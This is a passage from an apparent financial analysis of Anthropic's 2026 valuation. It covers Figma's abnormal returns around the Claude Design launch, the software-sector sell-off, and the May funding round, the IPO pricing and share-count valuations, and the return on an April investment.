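On 14 April, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.2 percent on hopes of new talks to end the war between the United States and Iran, according to AM 590 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/14/2026* (2026). Figma's abnormal return was therefore −4.0 − 1.2 = −5.2 percentage points. The table repeats this calculation for the whole week, using index figures from Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026).

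| Date | News | Figma's close | Figma's change | S&P 500's change | Abnormal return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Software shares rebound | $19.17 | +5.6% | +1.0% | +4.6 |
| 14 April | Report of the design tool | $18.41 | −4.0% | +1.2% | −5.2 |
| 15 April | Software shares rally again | $20.33 | +10.4% | +0.8% | +9.6 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 released | $20.32 | 0.0% | +0.3% | −0.3 |
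| 17 April | Claude Design launched | $18.90 | −7.0% | +1.2% | −8.2 |

Figma more than made up the first loss within a day, which weakens the case that the report had changed investors' view of the company. Its shares also move a lot without any news from Anthropic. Equibles' *FIG · Figma, Inc* (2026) puts their annual volatility at 76 percent. Dividing by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year gives a daily standard deviation of about 4.8 percent, so an abnormal loss of 5 points is ordinary. If the share's moves followed a bell curve, a move of at least 8.2 points in either direction would occur about one day in eleven.

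The timing on 17 April is more persuasive evidence than the size of the fall. Figma's shares went from a clear gain to a clear loss on a day when the market rose strongly, and Twelve Data recorded heavier trading in them than on any other day between 6 April and 6 May.

Comparing Figma with other software companies strengthens the case further. The usual yardstick is the iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund, which holds shares in more than a hundred of them. Briefing.com gives the fund's gain for the week as 13.9 percent, with gains of 5.4 percent on Monday, 4.4 percent on Wednesday and 1.7 percent on Thursday. The gain for Tuesday and Friday combined follows from these:

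1.139 ÷ (1.054 × 1.044 × 1.017) = 1.018, or 1.8 percent

Over those two days, when the Anthropic news came out, Figma lost 10.7 percent, about 12.5 points worse than the fund. Over the other three days, which had no news of the design tool, Figma gained 16.6 percent and the fund 11.9 percent, although on Thursday Figma was flat while the fund rose. The fund is an imperfect benchmark because it gives the most weight to the largest companies, and some of those, such as Microsoft and Oracle, sell computing capacity to AI developers. But it would take a large error in the benchmark to produce a 12.5-point gap.

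Other news about a company can also distort the comparison. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, resigned from Figma's board on 14 April, and Figma disclosed it the same day, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. Investors may have reacted to his resignation as well as to the report. The two effects are hard to separate because the resignation made Anthropic's plans to compete with Figma more believable.

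Figma's later drop of 9.7 percent, on 23 April, coincided with a fall across software stocks. The software fund lost 5.8 percent that day, equal to more than half of Figma's drop, after the business-software company ServiceNow reported results and fell 17.6 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Particle.news' *Figma Slides 9% After Anthropic Unveils Claude Design* linked Figma's decline to the launch six days before, which shows how easily a headline can give the wrong cause.

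### What the falls say about Anthropic's value

The launch-day fall is good evidence that some public investors thought Anthropic could take business from Figma, because they traded their own or their clients' money and acted within hours. The fall also supports one assumption behind the $800 billion offers, that Anthropic could sell to people other than programmers.

The fall is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would succeed. A share price combines the chance of a loss with its size, so a 7 percent fall could reflect a 7 percent chance that Figma would become worthless or a 35 percent chance that it would lose a fifth of its value. Investors who believed either would have thought Figma would probably escape serious harm.

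The value that Figma's shareholders lost also does not necessarily go to Anthropic. If AI makes design work cheap, customers may keep most of the saving, and other suppliers may win the business that Figma loses. The Information's report named Google's Stitch and the startup Gamma as competitors to the new tool.

The sums are also tiny compared with Anthropic's valuation. Figma's $1.42 share price fall on 17 April removed about $0.8 billion of market value, based on the roughly 536 million shares that Equibles lists for November. Including the 14 April fall, which the shares had already recovered, the total is $1.2 billion. The offers exceeded Anthropic's February valuation by $420 billion, so even if all $1.2 billion had moved from Figma to Anthropic, it would have accounted for 0.3 percent of the increase.

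### The earlier sell-off

The April falls followed a much larger decline that journalists had also linked to Anthropic. At the end of February, the software fund stood at $81.57, 31 percent below its twelve-month high, according to Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026). Claw Times connected the year's losses to Anthropic's earlier launches, including the office agent Cowork and its plugins. Investors feared that the largest AI companies would come to dominate the software business, and TechCrunch noted that they called this fear the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online. On 10 April, ServiceNow fell more than 7 percent and Salesforce more than 3 percent after Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents and Meta presented a new model, according to Barchart's *Stocks settle mixed awaiting US Iran peace talks*, so this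 fall cannot be attributed to Anthropic alone. Because the sell-off as a whole was large and lasted for months, it is better evidence than Figma's two bad days that investors took the threat seriously. It is harder to attribute to Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI, Google and Meta posed a similar threat and the war was also moving share prices.

The sector then recovered sharply in the week of the offers. On Monday 13 April, Benzinga's *Software Stocks Were Called Dead* (2026) reported the sector's best day in a year, with 112 of the fund's 117 companies rising. Malik (2026), *Oracle Stock Tops S&P 500 Winners Today*, reported in its headline that an analyst saw the "Anthropic fear trade" unwinding. By Friday the fund had completed its best week in 25 years, according to a MarketWatch summary in Options Analysis Suite's *IGV Latest News* (2026). Software shares rose 14 percent in the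 week when investors were reportedly offering to more than double Anthropic's price, which is hard to reconcile with the view that falling software shares are a sign that Anthropic is gaining value.

MarketWatch reported one analyst's explanation that AI companies were rationing computing capacity and that this was good for traditional software. Anthropic's shortage of capacity that spring made it less likely to take other companies' customers soon, even if its products were better.

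### Replies from analysts and software companies

The day before the report, analysts at the brokerage BTIG began covering Adobe and Figma with neutral ratings and said that AI was "raising a host of questions about the future of the creative ecosystem". They wanted more confidence about how AI would reshape creative work before recommending Adobe.

A more skeptical user recorded the data passing between his browser and Claude Design. His article, *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, reports that the tool consisted of the ordinary Opus 4.7 model, a long set of written instructions, 55 tools and a second agent that checked the work. If that is right, the product contained little technology that Figma could not also use, since anyone could buy access to the model and Figma already built assistants on Anthropic's models. This is only partly reassuring for Figma,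 because many other companies could also copy the product and compete with Figma. The article also lists falls of 2.7 percent for Adobe, 4.7 percent for Wix and 3 percent for GoDaddy as launch-day moves, but these are the figures from 14 April.

Canva, another design company, cooperated with Anthropic. In a statement on Anthropic's launch page, Canva welcomed users' ability to move drafts from Claude Design into Canva to edit and publish them. Companies that appear on a launch page have usually agreed to praise the product, but the arrangement shows one way a design company could gain from the tool.

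Figma faced new competition from Adobe, an old rival, as well as from Anthropic. By September, Adobe was asking designers who used Figma and similar software to test Project Oasis, a web-based design tool whose AI follows a brand's style, according to Insider Monkey's *Adobe Is Inviting Figma Users to Test a New AI Design Tool*. Figma responded by selling more AI. It introduced a design agent and began charging for AI credits, which customers spend when they use its AI features.

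### Share prices and results after April

Adobe's shares recovered within days. On 22 April, after the company announced a $25 billion share buyback, they rose 3.5 percent to $255.94, about 3 percent above their price before the launch, according to Briefing.com. Figma's shares took longer. They closed as low as $16.87 on 29 April, but Equibles' figures imply a price of about $21 in late May, above their $20.32 close the day before the launch.

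Figma's sales gave no sign of the harm that investors had feared:

| Quarter of 2026 | Figma's forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $315–317 million | $333 million |
| Second | $348–350 million | $370 million |
| Third | $373–375 million | $391 million |

Figma's revenue was 48 percent higher than a year before in the second quarter and 43 percent higher in the third. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose 36 percent in the year to September. The first quarter ended before Claude Design existed, so only the second and third quarters test its effect, and their results don't show how fast Figma would have grown without it. Large customers also tend to change design software slowly, so losses may take more than two quarters to appear.

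Figma's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading on 4 November, even though the third-quarter results it published that day beat analysts' estimates (EconoTimes, *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices*, 2026). Figma had also given customers more access to its AI tools without raising prices, which may have made investors worry about its costs. By mid-November the shares were back at about $19, close to their price before the April report.

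Figma's sales had grown while its share price had not, so investors were paying less for each dollar of its revenue. In April the company was worth about $10 billion, or 7.5 times its annualized first-quarter revenue. In mid-November it was worth $10.4 billion, or 6.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The fear of AI competition may explain part of the decline in this multiple, but slower growth would also lower it.

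Software shares as a whole did better than Figma's. The iShares fund traded at $86.67 on 21 April, according to Options Analysis Suite's *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV) Expected Move* (2026). By 2 December it had risen 16 percent to $100.47, according to iShares (2026), but it was still 15 percent below its high before the sell-off. Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between April and October, so its growth in those months did not require the rest of the software industry to lose value.

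## What investors paid from May to November 2026

An investor who bought Anthropic shares at an $800 billion valuation in mid-April 2026 would have had a paper gain of about 52 percent when the company priced its stock-market listing in November, and about 122 percent by 3 December. Comparing the headline valuations overstates the gain at the listing, because Anthropic issued many new shares between April and November. The gain came from revenue growth that the April bidders could only hope for.

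### From the $900 billion reports to the May round

On 29 April, two weeks after the first reports of the $800 billion offers, Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic was weighing offers above $900 billion. A deal at that price would value Anthropic above OpenAI. The sources were again unnamed, and Anthropic had not accepted any of the offers.

The price then did not change for a month. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced its Series H round of $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion pre-money. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month. If it had been growing by 46 percent per 30 days since early April, it was about $40 billion on 29 April, when the press first mentioned the $900 billion valuation. That valuation was therefore about 22 times revenue at the time and 19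 times when the round closed. The most likely explanation is that the parties agreed on a price around the end of April and kept it while sales continued to rise.

Named investors paid the May price, though not all of the $65 billion came from investors making a new judgment about the company. Amazon and other cloud companies had committed $15 billion of it earlier. Forge Global's entries for the round add up to $65 billion only if they include $5.5 billion of shares priced at $20.93 and $50.48, which probably came from old convertible notes. That leaves about $44.5 billion at the full price of $589.01 a share, more than the whole February round. Some of this came from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which had a commercial interest in Anthropic's growth.

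### Operating results and spending commitments

Anthropic (2026) publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October, without a price or number of shares. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. The table uses figures Rijo reports from the two filings, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
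| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion | −35 percent |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion | +8 percent |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3 percent |

The net losses were much larger, but they came mostly from the convertible-note charge, which cost no cash.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the business was getting worse. The slowdown in quarterly revenue growth, from 144 to 47 percent, mattered more to a buyer, because a price of 20 or 30 times revenue depends on continued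 growth.

The amendment also disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. The commitment to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts the total at nearly $901 billion by the time the company set its price range.

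Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895 billion in commitments comes to about $45 billion a year, or a little more than half of Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic can meet those commitments if its sales keep growing, but if sales fell by half, they would take all of its revenue. Its commitments were much smaller when investors made their offers in April, so the later prices were for a company that had more capacity but could also lose more.

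Anthropic warned in the same amendment that its models might "imminently" speed up AI research enough to reach a threshold in its safety policy. Rijo notes that this could bring extra safety rules. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors could see this as a reason to pay a very high price or to stay away, depending on how optimistic they are.

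### Why talk of $2 trillion faded

In early October, before the public filing, people involved in the planned listing were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. By 10 November, the top of the price range corresponded to $1.4 trillion. *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, traces the decline in steps:

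- Early October: $2 trillion.
- After Anthropic briefed investors on its financial performance: $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion.
- 6 November, the day after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent: $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

The biggest drop in price came when investors saw the numbers, before the market fell on 5 November. That fall erased about $2.3 trillion of share value, the largest one-day loss on record, but it explains only part of the decline. Three large prospective investors also told The Wall Street Journal that the price had to come down, and one of them suggested about $1 trillion.

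It is less clear which figures discouraged them. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, because traders already knew that its models had gone through a difficult period. *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026) reported that several analysts thought a lot had to go right for new shareholders to beat the market, even at a price below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion then under discussion. Varun Datta of Truth Ventures similarly told Reuters that "much of that success is already reflected in the price".

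The $2 trillion figure was also never a price anyone had paid, and bankers have reasons to start low. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expect lets investors bid the price up. The final price did rise above the range.

### Two valuations from one price range

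On 10 November, Anthropic proposed to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. Valuations in that day's headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *How to Read an AI Headline* that the filing supports all of these figures, because each uses a different share count.

The lower count includes only shares that would exist after the offering. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives it as 13.09 billion. The higher one is fully diluted, and dividing $1.405 trillion by $78 shows that it was about 18.0 billion:

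13.09 billion × $78 = $1.02 trillion

18.0 billion × $78 = $1.4 trillion

The $968 billion in some headlines is the lower count at $74, the middle of the range.

Options and unvested stock that Anthropic had promised to employees account for 2.85 billion shares of the difference. Adding only those gives Bot Mutiny's top figure of $1.24 trillion. The other 2.1 billion shares probably include stock reserved for Amazon's old notes. Forge Global lists 163 million cheap shares in the May round, or 1.63 billion after the share split described below.

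The fully diluted figure is the fair one to compare with $800 billion, because private rounds normally use that count, and the share counts show that Anthropic's did. The company split its shares ten for one in September (东方财富网, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分*, 2026), so the 1.638 billion shares implied by the May round became 16.4 billion. Adding the roughly 1.1 billion that Anthropic planned to sell in November makes 17.5 billion, within 3 percent of the fully diluted count. The lower count of 13.09 billion is smaller than May's 16.4 billion, although the company had bought back no shares and was about to issue more.

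Comparing valuations based on different share counts misled some readers. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, compared the $1.02 trillion figure with the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier, which looks like a fall of about a third. The earlier figure was probably fully diluted, since the range on that basis was $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, close to what investors had been discussing four days before. If so, the top of the range was only about 7 percent below $1.5 trillion.

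A fully diluted valuation slightly overstates what a company is worth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the employees' options and stock units by the full listing price, but employees must pay to exercise their options. An option to buy an $83 share for $10 is worth about $73. The April and May valuations have the same flaw, so it barely affects the comparison.

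### The listing and trading since

On 17 November, Anthropic's amended filing still offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic set the final price at $83. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 trillion, though it was about $1.1 trillion on the lower share count. By the close, Anthropic and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the same price.

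This was the first time that investors with no connection to Anthropic could compete openly for a large number of its shares. They bought more shares than the company had first planned to sell, and at a higher price than it first asked, even though AP described a nervous market after the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. The suppliers' $26 billion is weaker evidence, for the same reason as in the private rounds.

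Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at just over $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares fell to about $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026). By 12:17 that day, investors had traded 312 million shares worth about $30 billion, nearly three times the secondary trading in all American startups that Zheng and Wilkins counted for a whole year.

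Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at that moment, with the shares at $96. This was lower than the $1.5 trillion reported that morning at $83 a share, even though the shares had risen 16 percent, because the website used the lower share count.

The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85, below the listing price, as technology stocks fell more widely. They then rose quickly and on 30 November closed above $100 for the first time, at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they rose another 8.3 percent to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) gives the price that day as $121, up 46 percent in five days.

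At $121, the fully diluted valuation was about $2.2 trillion. Between the late-November low and 3 December, the valuation rose by about $850 billion, more than the $800 billion valuation in the April offers. One possible reason is that Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq 100, which *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicted would lift the shares further. Funds that copy the index have to buy its members at any price, and other investors may buy before they do.

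### The return on an April investment

If the $800 billion was a pre-money valuation, an April investor would have paid about $546 a share, or $54.56 adjusted for the ten-for-one split. The May price was $589.01, or $58.90 adjusted for the split. An investment of $10 million in April would have bought about 183,000 post-split shares.

| Date | Price per share | Value of $10 million invested in April | Gain |
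|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May, Series H | $58.90 | $10.8 million | 8 percent |
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $15.2 million | 52 percent |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $17.8 million | 78 percent |
| Late November, lowest price | $73.85 | $13.5 million | 35 percent |
| 3 December | $121 | $22.2 million | 122 percent |

Anthropic's valuation rose 88 percent between the offers and the listing, from $800 billion to $1.5 trillion. The share price rose only 52 percent because the fully diluted share count grew from 14.7 billion, adjusted for the split, to about 18 billion.

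The exact return depends on unpublished terms. If the $800 billion was a post-money figure for a $50 billion round, the April price would have been about $51.15 and the gain at the listing 62 percent. If the bidders had counted the shares that Amazon and Google were about to receive, they would have paid about $52.36 and gained 59 percent. The example also assumes that an April round would not have changed what later investors paid.

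It was also a paper gain. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, about 2 percent of the total, and early investors usually can't sell freely until some months after a listing.

A rising stock market explains little of the increase in what investors paid. US share indexes closed at seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), so the market was roughly back at its April level.

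### Revenue multiples fell, then recovered

Investors paid less per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in May than the bidders had offered in April, and still less at the listing. Dina puts the revenue run rate at $81 billion on 31 October, the last figure before the listing, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

| Date | Valuation | Latest run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April, offers | $800 billion | $30 billion | 26.7 |
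| 28 May, Series H | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| 18 November, listing | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18.5 |
| 3 December | $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

Part of the money that investors paid in later rounds added to Anthropic's cash, so the price of the business without its cash fell further relative to revenue. The April offers valued the business at 25 times revenue after subtracting an estimated $48 billion of cash. At the listing, the multiple was about 15 after subtracting the $131 billion that Anthropic held in June and the $118 billion it had just raised. The second multiple is approximate because Anthropic's cash balance had changed since June.

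The last multiple in the table is too high because the run rate was a month old. If the run rate rose by another $10 billion in November, the multiple on 3 December was about 24. The April multiple is also about 24 after the same kind of correction, so public investors were again valuing Anthropic at roughly the same multiple of revenue as the April bidders, though its revenue had about tripled.

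The 52 percent gain at the listing splits into revenue growth, the change in the multiple, and the growth in the share count:

(81 ÷ 30) × (18.5 ÷ 26.7) ÷ (18.0 ÷ 14.66) = 2.70 × 0.69 ÷ 1.23 = 1.52

Only revenue growth contributed to the gain, and the other two factors offset nearly half of its effect. Because the multiple was lower, the listing price required less future growth than the April offers. In the scenario applied earlier to the $800 billion valuation, Anthropic needed to grow 82 percent a year for four years. In the same scenario, it needed to grow 66 percent a year at the listing price and about 83 percent at $2.2 trillion.

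### Why the later price does not prove the April price fair

A fair price in April could reflect only what buyers and sellers knew then, not the seven further months of sales reflected in the listing price. At the listing's multiple and share count, an April investor needed the run rate to grow 78 percent in seven months, to about $53 billion, to break even. It reached $81 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue projection for 2028. If the run rate had reached only $45 billion, the investor would have lost about 15 percent, and probably more, because slower growth would also have lowered the multiple.

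An overpriced investment can still make a profit, so we can't work out from one outcome what the chances were. Suppose that in April Anthropic had a 30 percent chance of being worth $1.5 trillion by November and a 70 percent chance of being worth $300 billion. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is $660 billion, so $800 billion was too much to pay, but a buyer would still have made a large profit if the company had reached $1.5 trillion.

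The later prices also don't show which April price was fair, because buyers at very different April prices all made money. Buyers at the tender offer's $350 billion valuation and at Caplight's $688 billion were both ahead by November. A buyer in the late-April secondary market, who paid the equivalent of $68.20 a share at a $1 trillion valuation, was ahead even at the late-November low. These valuations differ almost threefold, so they cannot all have been fair in the same month.

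It is also unclear which later price to compare the April offers with. They look like much less of a bargain against the low of $73.85 than against the price of $121 about a week later, and the business is unlikely to have changed that much in between.

The $900 billion valuation is more useful for judging April because it appeared in the press only 15 days after the first reports of the offers, but even that price was based on higher sales. Applying the May investors' pre-money multiple of 19 to April's $30 billion run rate values the company at about $575 billion. To justify $800 billion, the bidders had to count growth that had not yet happened in mid-April and decide how much of it to pay for.
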